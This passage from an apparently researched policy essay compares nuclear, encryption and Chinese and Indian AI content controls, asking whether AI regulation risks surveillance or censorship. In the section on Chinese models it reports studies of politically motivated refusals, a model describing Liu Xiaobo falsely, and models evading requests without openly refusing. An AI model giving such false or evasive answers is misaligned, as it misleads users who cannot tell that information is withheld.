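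None of these countries came under authoritarian control, and critics of nuclear power often won there. The press exposed the bugging of Traube, which contributed to the West German interior minister's resignation in 1978. Austrians voted that year not to open their only nuclear power plant, which was already finished. France closed Superphénix in the late 1990s, and Germany shut down its last reactors in 2023. The NSA's telephone database somewhat resembled what Jungk expected, but the agency did not build it to protect plutonium.

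The forecast's accuracy depends on what it was about. Peter Bradford, a member of the commission that regulates American reactors, complained at a symposium that nobody had defined "civil liberties" after nearly two hours (Bradford (1981), in *Response*). Ayres was partly right if the forecast was about plant workers losing privacy and police spying on protesters, but if it was about democracies turning into police states, it has failed so far.

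But the world Ayres feared never arrived in the United States. President Carter put off the commercial use of plutonium indefinitely in 1977, mainly because he feared that more countries would build bombs. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but by then companies had little financial reason to go ahead. Ayres also expected the harshest measures to follow a theft, and there is no public record of anyone stealing enough plutonium for a bomb from a civilian programme. *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency* warned that emergency measures could set precedents for later governments, but no act of nuclear terrorism has tested that warning. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 were milder tests, and neither led to martial law.

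France is the best available test of the prediction because it built a plutonium industry. It separates plutonium at La Hague on the Channel coast, and French reactors have used some of it as fuel since 1987, so armed convoys carry it across the country. The government keeps many of the security arrangements secret. Yet France has remained a democracy, which suggests that the small scale of the plutonium trade elsewhere only partly explains why the predicted police state did not appear. But a few state-controlled companies do most of this work at a few sites, while Ayres was writing about a large private trade, which would be harder to guard without watching more people.

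### Are AI chips like uranium?

People on several sides of the AI debate appeal to this history. In July 2024 the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz said Biden administration officials had told them that the government once classified "whole entire areas of physics" and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI, according to Fortune (2024). This is only their account of the meeting. In 2026 the White House adviser David Sacks endorsed a similar account by Andreessen, according to the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026). Supporters of international oversight more often mention the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), by a partner at Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, argues that if AI is like the bomb, a private company should not decide how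 the military may use it.

For safety rules, the comparison depends mainly on whether governments can control AI chips the way they control uranium and plutonium. Both are physical things that only a few organizations can make. Chip production is even more concentrated, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips with machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. But uranium has few large users, with around 440 power reactors in about 30 countries. AI chips are in data centres that serve hundreds of millions of people, and smaller companies and universities own some too.

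The difference in civilian uses probably matters more. Almost all civilian uranium goes into making electricity. An inspector who knows where the fuel is does not need to know how households and businesses use the power, so they keep their privacy. An AI chip can help design a drug, answer a private medical question or train a dangerous model, and it looks the same from outside in each case. An inspector needs some information about the computation to tell these uses apart. To avoid this, one draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes limiting the connections between chips so that people could run existing models but not train large new ones.

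Chips are also harder to detect. Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can find at some distance, and chips give off nothing comparable. A large data centre is still difficult to hide, because it needs a lot of power and cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for secret data centres with satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and whistleblowers. These methods are much less effective for a small cluster in an ordinary building. But nuclear material can be hard to find too, as Ayres pointed out about plutonium in a closed container.

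Inspections of nuclear sites are already quite intrusive. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and its inspectors measure material on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes similar checks for data centres, such as jointly monitored entrances and cameras pointed at the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says physical inspections are possible now but take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. Counting chips would not expose anyone's conversations with a chatbot, but checking what the chips compute might, unless engineers develop a reliable way to do it without reading the data.

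### The best arguments on each side

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, makes the strongest case for the comparison. He limits the comparison to training AI models on thousands of specialized chips, which excludes most users. He finds that countries have already accepted similar burdens. Nearly all countries tell inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. He roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. The strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures. But Baker's optimism depends on preparations, above all ways to check chips without exposing private data or trade secrets.

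The same history also gives critics reason to worry. Early IAEA inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb anyway. Countries responded by giving inspectors more access, in some cases at two hours' notice. Baker recommends a similar path for AI, starting with a limited system that governments can expand quickly when they have the political will. That is sensible advice for catching cheats, but it also closely resembles the process Volokh describes, in which a modest first step makes a more intrusive one cheaper. The nuclear system did grow this way, though its inspectors mainly gained access to facilities and records, and they have no power to arrest or silence anyone.

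In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that AI has no equivalent of plutonium. Smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced chips to China despite American export controls, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms could reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards for particular uses, like those for aircraft and medicines. The smuggling is a serious problem, and in April 2026 Congress was still working on a bill to stop it, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). But a control that some smugglers evade is still useful if it keeps most of the chips out of the wrong hands, and nuclear controls have been evaded too.

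Trained models are harder to control through chips. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 studies, Hatz (2025) notes that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, has no direct nuclear parallel. A thief who takes plutonium leaves less behind, and the police might recover it, but a copied model, as Howard pointed out, is easy to pass on. Counting chips would help very little once copies are in circulation, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A government that still wanted to stop the model's use would have to search private computers, much as Ayres expected the police to search houses for plutonium.

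## Export controls on encryption

Encryption is a closer match to AI than the bomb design that The Progressive wanted to print. Encryption and the design are both information, but hardly anyone needed the design, while banks, businesses and private citizens came to depend on encryption even as officials warned that it would help enemies and criminals. For decades, anyone exporting encryption from the United States needed the same kind of licence as an arms dealer. The government lifted most of these controls in January 2000.

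Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and in a well-designed system an eavesdropper has to try one key after another until one works. Each additional binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) estimates that a personal computer in 1992 could find a 40-bit key in about a month. The same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years to find a 56-bit key.

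### Why encryption counted as a weapon

After the Second World War, almost nobody except armies and governments bought encryption equipment, so the State Department put all of it on the munitions list. One of its officials later defended the listing in court papers quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). He said that foreign militaries had always used encryption to hide their communications, that terrorists and drug smugglers could use it too, and that American agencies would be able to read less as it spread.

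In the 1970s, academics began to publish important work on encryption. The NSA hoped for legal control over this research, similar to what the Department of Energy claimed over nuclear bomb designs, but an expert committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers. An NSA employee also warned a professional society that a talk by Stanford researchers could violate the export laws, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The researchers consulted the university's lawyers, and the talk went ahead.

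Export licences gave officials much more influence. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, compared the munitions list with the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. The State Department could refuse a munitions licence on grounds as general as the national interest. It had no deadline, and no court could review its decision. The Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days and needed a specific reason to refuse, and its decisions could be challenged in court.

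The Council concluded that the controls were meant both to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. No law stopped Americans from using encryption at home. But a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to pay for two versions, so it often sold everyone the weaker version allowed for export. Diffie and Landau think the government came to value the controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for the foreign one. If they are right, officials repurposed a power over foreign trade to limit what Americans could buy, and Congress never voted on that use.

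The licences also discouraged criticism. Companies told the Council that they were "effectively at the mercy" of the regulators and so had good reason to keep their complaints private. Broadcasters had behaved similarly when their licences came up for renewal.

### Zimmermann and PGP

In 1991 a Senate bill included a non-binding resolution that, if made law, would have required manufacturers to build "trap doors" into secure communications equipment so that the government could read messages. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, responded by writing Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. He gave it away that June so that Americans would have it before the government could ban it. The resolution failed, and PGP soon spread around the world.

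Exporting such a program without a licence was a felony, and federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993. He said other people had put PGP on the internet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted*. Zimmermann swore in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* that customs officers questioned him at an airport near Washington in November 1994 and refused to let him have a lawyer present. The government closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges or giving a reason. Dubois (1996) thought his client might not have broken the law, but also suggested in *News Release* that the government might have feared a ruling that posting a program online is not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional.

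By then the rules had become rather absurd. In 1994, officials told the engineer Philip Karn that he could export a textbook containing encryption programs but needed a licence to export the same programs on a disk. The following year MIT Press published PGP's source code, the text of the program, as a book in a typeface that a scanner could read. The publisher had asked the State Department whether the book needed a licence, but the department never answered.

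Zimmermann was afraid of a police state too, but he thought it would come from surveillance. He compared opening paper letters to catching fish one at a time with a hook, and scanning everyone's email to driftnet fishing. He warned that a future government could follow its opponents so closely that it would be "nearly immune to democratic challenge", a fear of lock-in much like Thiel's. The NSA's telephone database later showed that he was right about mass surveillance, though no police state followed.

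### The Clipper chip

On April 16, 1993, the Clinton administration proposed a compromise. It would offer the public encryption much stronger than the existing government standard, on a chip called Clipper, but the government would be able to get the keys. This arrangement is called key escrow. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) explains how it would work for telephone calls:

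1. Each chip has its own permanent key. Two separate organizations each hold one part of it, and neither part is of any use alone.
2. At the start of a call, the chip sends a short block of data. This contains its serial number and the key for that call, which it has encrypted with its permanent key.
3. Police who have a court order record the call and read the serial number with a key that is common to all the chips.
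4. They take the serial number and the court order to the two organizations and receive both parts of the permanent key. With these they can unlock the key for the call and listen to it.

The US government had hurried to develop Clipper, an encryption system that let it decrypt calls, after it learned that the telephone company AT&T planned to sell a phone encryption device without such access. It persuaded AT&T to switch to Clipper and promised to buy many of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each.

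The White House called the programme voluntary but did not rule out restricting other encryption. It said Americans had no automatic right to "an unbreakable commercial encryption product". Podesta, a White House aide who answered questions about Clipper that July, admitted that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps would buy something else. He expected most customers to choose Clipper anyway because it was secure and easy to use. He also argued that Clipper would strengthen privacy, because officials could not decrypt a call until they had certified their legal authority to two independent organizations.

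Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes finding a flaw in the system while he was a researcher at AT&T. The NSA had given him a card with a related chip and agreed that he could publish his results. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had checked the block of data meant for the police. But the check relied on a 16-bit number, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed the check, and that block would contain nothing the police could use. The call would still be encrypted, and the government's keys would not decrypt it.

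The government replied in June 1994 with NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It pointed out that the flaw did not expose users to eavesdroppers, and that the trick took about 28 minutes, too long to wait for a phone call to connect. It added that anyone who wanted to evade the police would probably use a different device. This was a reasonable defence of the chip, but it conceded the critics' main objection to the programme, that criminals could avoid it.

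Blaze thinks that Clipper would have failed even without the flaw. It required special hardware at a time when software could encrypt messages at almost no cost, and the database of keys would have been an attractive target for spies. Customers also had to trust a secret method designed by the NSA. Participation was voluntary, and nearly every company declined. AT&T was the only one that ever brought out a full product. Officials tried again under the name "key recovery", and 11 experts responded with *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998). The government had given up by the end of the decade.

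### Bernstein's lawsuit

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while he was a graduate student at Berkeley, partly as a political statement. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which are common formulas that turn data into a short code. Snuffle showed how to build encryption out of a hash function. Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department said he needed a licence for the program, his instructions in English and even his academic paper. It dropped the claim about the paper only after he sued in February 1995.

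In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. The government argued on appeal that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. In May 1999, two of the three appeals judges rejected this argument. They reasoned that programmers write source code partly for other people to read, much as economists draw graphs. They also held that speech does not lose its protection just because it has a practical function.

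The Ninth Circuit objected mainly to officials' "boundless discretion". An official could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, and no court could review the refusal. The government promised that officials would be fair. In reasoning close to the republican idea of domination, the court considered this promise irrelevant because the power could make scientists censor themselves even if nobody ever abused it.

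The judges contrasted the export rules with building permits. A city could punish a hostile newspaper by refusing it a permit for a new printing plant, but it would rarely get the chance, whereas the export rules gave officials regular control over what scientists published. By this logic, licensing each AI model would threaten free speech more than requiring a permit for each data centre, if models count as speech. The ruling left open whether they do, because it did not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The weights of an AI model resemble object code more than source code because people can't read them directly.

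In September 1999 the appeals court withdrew the ruling and agreed to rehear the case, according to the Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government changed the export rules before that hearing, and the court sent the case back to Patel. In 2003 she ruled that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

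### Why the controls receded

The government had been loosening the rules since 1983, long before anyone sued. In 1992 it agreed to quickly approve exports of certain software with keys of no more than 40 bits. In May 1996 the National Research Council opposed any ban on encryption within the United States and recommended that export controls be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated". Gilmore (1996) posted the recommendations in *NRC Cryptography Report*.

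Late that year President Clinton moved most encryption from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's. The transfer should have brought deadlines and judicial review, but the Commerce Department's new encryption rules provided little of either. They required a decision within 90 days unless officials referred the case to the president, who had no deadline. Some of the State Department's staff moved along with the work. The larger change came on January 14, 2000, when new rules allowed companies to export strong encryption in mass-market products without a special licence.

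Commerce and foreign supply probably did the most to loosen the controls. Online shopping and banking needed strong encryption, and European and Asian companies were willing to sell it if American companies could not. The munitions rules did not require officials to consider whether a foreign buyer could get the same product elsewhere, so the rules could cost an American company a sale without keeping encryption from the buyer. The end of the Cold War also made such losses harder to justify.

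Litigation mattered less. Bernstein's case gave the government a reason to loosen the rules on published source code before the rehearing. But companies mostly sold object code, which the ruling did not cover, so the case cannot explain why the government also loosened the rules on their products.

Technical failure had a more indirect effect. The controls could not stop PGP, a free program that anyone could copy. They still worked against large companies, which needed export markets and could not operate in secret, so the government could limit the spread of encryption through them as long as the industry's losses stayed small. When Clipper failed, the government lost its best plan for allowing strong encryption while still being able to read encrypted messages.

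### What police and spies lost

The government had a serious case for restricting encryption. Wiretaps help convict criminals, and intercepted messages have sometimes decided battles. Even weak encryption could hurt the NSA, because its equipment has only a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. If a large share of the world's messages had used 40-bit keys, the agency could have cracked any one of them but could not have sorted them all fast enough. Officials also accepted limits on their proposal, such as requiring a court order for Clipper wiretaps.

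The police lost little at first. Blaze cites the official count of American wiretaps for 2010, ten years after the government relaxed the controls. Police encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 cases, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. He explains that messages usually exist in readable form somewhere, such as on a suspect's computer, and that the police learned to look there.

These figures probably understate the problem. Police may not request a wiretap that they expect to fail, and the count leaves out foreign intelligence and locked phones. It also predates the messaging apps that now encrypt billions of conversations by default. The intelligence agencies' losses are mostly secret. Senior intelligence officials told the Council that they expected to read less in the long run whatever the government did, and hoped only to slow the decline. The controls may well have done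 that for some years.

The forecast that police would be unable to do their job was therefore wrong for at least a decade. Intelligence agencies probably did lose information, as predicted, but the benefits of wider encryption outweighed that loss. The National Research Council wanted encryption used more widely because it also protects companies and government agencies from criminals and foreign spies. By holding it back, the controls created a safety risk. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export encryption of the 1990s, and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

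### Later demands and the British order to Apple

The attacks of September 11, 2001 were an early test of whether the relaxed export controls would survive a crisis. Under the ratchet effect, the controls would have tightened again. The Patriot Act did expand surveillance, but the controls stayed relaxed, as Diffie and Landau pointed out in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*. In 2016 the FBI, relying on a 1789 law, asked a court to make Apple write software to help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. It withdrew the request after someone else opened the phone.

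Britain has gone further with its Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, which lets the home secretary give a company a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. Apple received one concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to most iCloud data on the user's devices, so that Apple cannot read the data even under a court order. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain. It also challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases.

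The government wanted to keep even the existence of the lawsuit secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. President Trump compared Britain's demand to Apple to something "you hear about with China", according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). In August, his director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The new order covers only British users, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026). The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second one in July 2026.

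On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) confirmed that the UK government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that confirming this would harm national security, but the judges said "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). The text of the notice is still secret, and the judges have not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a hearing on its lawfulness in the first half of 2027.

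The government's case is much the same as it was in 1993. The government argues that terrorists and child abusers must not be beyond the law's reach, that a judge can already authorize a search of someone's home, and that elected governments and judges should decide such matters, not technology companies. Apple argues that the Act does not let the government regulate what security Apple offers, and that the notice interferes with privacy more than necessary. Nobody has shown that Britain wants access to pursue political opponents. But if Apple holds the keys, later governments can demand them too, for purposes that are hard to predict.

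In some ways the British power is worse than Clipper. The Clinton administration announced Clipper publicly and let companies refuse it. Britain's order is compulsory, and the government has restricted what Apple may say about it, even to the United States Congress. New users in Britain have been without the feature for almost two years, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), and existing users will have to turn it off. The courts have limited the secrecy, but the order has already had much of its effect, and no judge has yet decided whether it is legal.

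### How far the reversal went

The American controls show that a government can give up power over a valuable technology even when its intelligence agencies want to keep it, though this took a long time. PGP came out more than eight years before the rules of 2000, and the first relaxations came even earlier. Encryption is still on the Commerce Department's control list. Because officials loosened the rules by regulation, a later administration could tighten them without asking Congress. In 2026, the government used export controls on an AI model.

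The conditions that helped loosen encryption controls in the 1990s may not apply to AI. The largest software companies lobbied against those controls because they were losing money. The largest AI developers might instead defend a licensing system, for the reasons Stigler gave. Foreign supply, however, may have a similar effect in both cases, since customers who cannot get an American model can turn to a Chinese one.

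The mistaken forecast about wiretaps gives some support to people who think officials exaggerate the danger of AI. But encryption spread gradually, so the police could find other ways to get evidence in the meantime. The government could also have tightened the rules again if the wiretap figures had turned out badly. Tightening the rules later would be little help if a dangerous AI model were already in circulation, or if the first clear evidence of danger were a catastrophe.

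## Political content rules for AI in China and India

American officials restricted encryption because of what enemies and criminals could do with it. In China, and briefly in India, official documents on AI safety have also covered the political content of a model's output. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Chinese AI rules use it to cover protecting personal data, keeping hackers out, and stopping chatbots from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system.

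### The Chinese measures of 2023

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. They cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not laboratories or firms that only use it internally. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony but also democracy and freedom. Values this broad give a company little guidance, but the article also prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, undermines social stability, or is "fake and harmful".

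Article 9 makes the provider responsible for its model's output as if it had produced the content itself. A company that discovers illegal content must stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. If a user does something illegal with the service, the company must act against the user, keep the records and report it. Officials can demand an explanation of the training data, and in serious cases they can order a company to suspend the service.

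Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. The Chinese threshold depends on a service's possible influence on the public, while the one in the white paper that Howard criticized depended on how capable a model is.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu describe China's "filing" process as government approval before release, which makes it a form of licensing. It has not generally kept products off the market. According to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator, 1,245 services had completed the process by October 31, 2026, 133 of them in the previous two months. Another 955 applications that run on an already filed model had registered with local offices.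 The notice does not report how many companies failed or gave up.

The Chinese government had first proposed harsher rules. Its April 2023 draft required a state safety review of every model and threatened fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*. The final version dropped those fines, limited the review to public services, and asked companies to take effective measures instead of guaranteeing results.

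### The security standard

A national committee called TC260 translated the measures into numbers in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), followed on November 1, 2025. Both list the same 31 risks in five groups, and both set the same minimum numbers of filter keywords and test questions:

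| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | none | 20 |
| Rights of other people | 7 | defamation, privacy, use of someone's likeness | none | 20 |
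| Special services | 2 | seriously wrong or useless answers in fields such as medicine | none | 20 |

The keyword library needs at least 10,000 entries in total and weekly updates. The main question bank needs at least 2,000 questions and monthly updates. Companies also build two other banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer.

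The assessment then runs roughly in this order:

1. Before collecting data from a source, the company checks a sample. If more than 5 percent of it is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use the source. It checks again after collecting the data.
2. The company filters all the training data. People then inspect at least 4,000 items, of which 96 percent must pass, and software inspects at least a tenth of the data, of which 98 percent must pass.
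3. During training, the company treats the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality.
4. The company tests the model on at least 1,000 questions with human judges and at least 1,000 with software. In each test, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
5. It tests at least 300 questions from each of the two smaller banks. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second.
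6. The company writes a report for the filing. If it did the assessment itself, the 2024 document requires the signatures of its legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts, though one person may fill two of these roles. After an important update, the company assesses the model again.

The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". On a test of 300 such questions, a model that refuses more than 15 fails. A company therefore can't comply by making its chatbot refuse every question about China. The standard is apparently meant to produce chatbots that talk about China in an acceptable way.

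The rules attach precise numbers to vague categories. The minimums for each risk account for only 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords, and the company has to choose both the keywords and the questions. It must guess what harms the national image, and officials can decide later whether it guessed correctly. Officials therefore have much of the discretion that San Francisco's supervisors had over laundries, although the procedure looks far more technical.

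In the 2025 version, the list of risks and the test methods are now "for reference", and the standard's code, GB/T, marks it as recommended. But the 90 percent requirement remains in the main text, and the introduction lists filing as one of the standard's uses, so a company that ignored it would take a considerable risk. The 2024 document told companies to act against users who entered forbidden content three times in a row or five times in a day, but companies now set and announce their own limits. Models that run on a user's device must have a keyword filter and keep safety logs that the user can export or the device can upload. Three services that run on phones completed the filing process in September and October 2026.

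Much of the standard concerns ordinary safety. Companies need consent to train on personal information and must give users a convenient way to keep their conversations out of training, such as a setting no more than four clicks away. Parents must be able to limit a child's use, and engineers must check for hidden backdoors. In 2026, labels on AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors drove stricter enforcement, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Even the core-values group includes terrorism and pornography, which many democracies also restrict. Calling the whole system censorship would be an exaggeration, but political content gets the most keywords. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang describe the 2023 measures as aimed particularly at the safety of information content.

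The dangers that most Western safety advocates worry about get little space. The 2024 document told companies to be cautious about AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for the use of AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons. It attached no test to this advice, and the main text of the 2025 standard leaves the advice out.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

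Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, in up to 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused about 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the five American models refused more than 3 percent. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. A false answer can mislead people more than a refusal, because they may not realize that anything is missing.

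Differences in training data could explain part of the gap, since decades of censorship have removed many subjects from the Chinese internet. But the Chinese models also refused far more often than the American ones when Pan and Xu asked in English, and the gap was much smaller for 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the 2023 measures took effect. This points toward regulation, although ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its low refusal rate. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown cause and effect. They also cite official reports on an enforcement campaign in 2025, during which companies such as 360 improved how accurately their systems blocked "politically sensitive and pornographic content".

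A refusal alone doesn't show whether a model is avoiding harm or politics. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes removing the political content from a request to see whether the model then answers. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter comparison on newer models. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the cities and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests about China, 24 percent of those about a foreign democracy and 29 percent of those about an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same request when it was set in China.

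The four models also refused 60 percent of requests to organize people, compared with 33 percent of requests to express an opinion. They refused 54 percent of requests to organize in *support* of the government. This pattern matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors cared more about collective action than about criticism. But the models also refused 42 percent of requests that criticized the government without organizing anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify critical requests, three of the four could distinguish organizing from expressing an opinion about 95 percent of the time. The models may refuse criticism anyway because a company risks punishment if it allows too much and loses little if it refuses too much, like the official in the Friedmans' argument about new drugs.

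However, Chinese law does not explain the whole gap. Four American models refused 23 percent of the requests about China and none of those about other places. The Chinese models also showed a much smaller difference between places when the researchers asked in Chinese. They then often evaded the request without openly refusing, so counting only refusals understates the restriction.

A government can also influence models through the text they learn from. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in Nature, found that commercial models answered more favourably about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026) names OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus as examples in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*. Neither company needs a Chinese licence to serve users elsewhere, so a democracy without AI safety laws may still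 get models that reflect another government's censorship.

### India's advisory of March 2024

In February 2024 a social media user posted an answer from Google's chatbot, Gemini, to the question "Is Modi a fascist?" Gemini replied that India's prime minister was "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", the South China Morning Post reported. According to Nover's *A warning from India*, Gemini cited his party's Hindu nationalism, suppression of dissent and violence toward religious minorities. The complaint was partly that Gemini was unfair, because it had given no clear answer to a similar question about Donald Trump.

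On February 23, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister for information technology from Modi's party, said Gemini's answer about Modi violated Rule 3(1)(b) of India's IT rules and several provisions of the criminal code (agency report in Rediff, *Govt warns Google AI tool over response on Modi*, 2024). Rule 3(1)(b) lists the kinds of content that platforms must keep users from sharing. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on political topics.

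A week later, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent platforms an advisory, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). It told them to:

- get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users, and label the output as possibly wrong
- keep users from sharing unlawful content through AI
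- prevent bias, discrimination and threats to "the integrity of the electoral process"
- mark AI-generated material that could serve as misinformation, so that someone could identify its source
- report to the ministry within 15 days on what they had done.

The ministry warned that breaking the underlying law could lead to prosecution. But it didn't define "unreliable", name an office that would grant permission, or set any criteria or deadline. Officials could have applied the permission requirement to any language model, since they all make mistakes. Google had just described Gemini with nearly the same word as "unreliable".

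The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's new AI advisory* (2024) linked the advisory to the answer about Modi and to the coming national election. The timing supports this, but the ministry may also have been worried about misinformation, since it presented the advisory as a continuation of its December advisory, which followed a series of deepfakes, so it is hard to say how far safety was a pretext. Whatever the motive, the requirement would have given the government a say over chatbots that answer questions about the government.

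Advisories are not binding under Indian law, according to IAPP's *India’s foray into regulating AI*. But the government had just told the upper house of parliament that failing to follow the December advisory would break the IT rules (Rajya Sabha, 2024). A platform that breaks those rules can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post. If the permission requirement had lasted, it could easily have become de facto licensing, a review that is voluntary in name but that firms cannot refuse in practice.

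The advisory lasted two weeks. Startups objected that it would hold back Indian AI, and Chandrasekhar soon said on social media that it did not apply to them. On March 15 the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and the report, according to Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*. Mondaq's *Navigating MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models* claims that eight large platforms still needed approval, but Khan (2024), in *MeitY revises advisory on AI and removes requirement of consent*, agrees with Lexplosion that platforms no longer needed it. The law firm notes also give different reasons for the change. Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, attributes it to public debate, while JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) points to ambiguities in the first version.

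### Older censorship and a quick retreat

China was already authoritarian before it regulated AI, with the state in control of the courts and the press. The list of forbidden content in a draft of its AI standard largely matched existing internet rules, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The 2024 document took its definition of "illegal and unhealthy information" directly from those rules. Critics of AI regulation in democracies predict that safety rules will grow into censorship, but China is not an example of that happening.

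But the Chinese case shows that the same testing procedure can serve very different purposes. If officials replaced the questions about subversion with questions about nerve gas, companies could keep the same refusal rates, reports and signatures. Officials could also make the opposite change, so a democracy that required refusal tests and let officials edit the list of topics would make it fairly easy to repurpose the tests for political censorship. A legislature can reduce this risk by listing specific physical harms in the statute and leaving out lawful political speech. Some laws, such as American state laws that make AI developers publish their safety plans, avoid the problem altogether.

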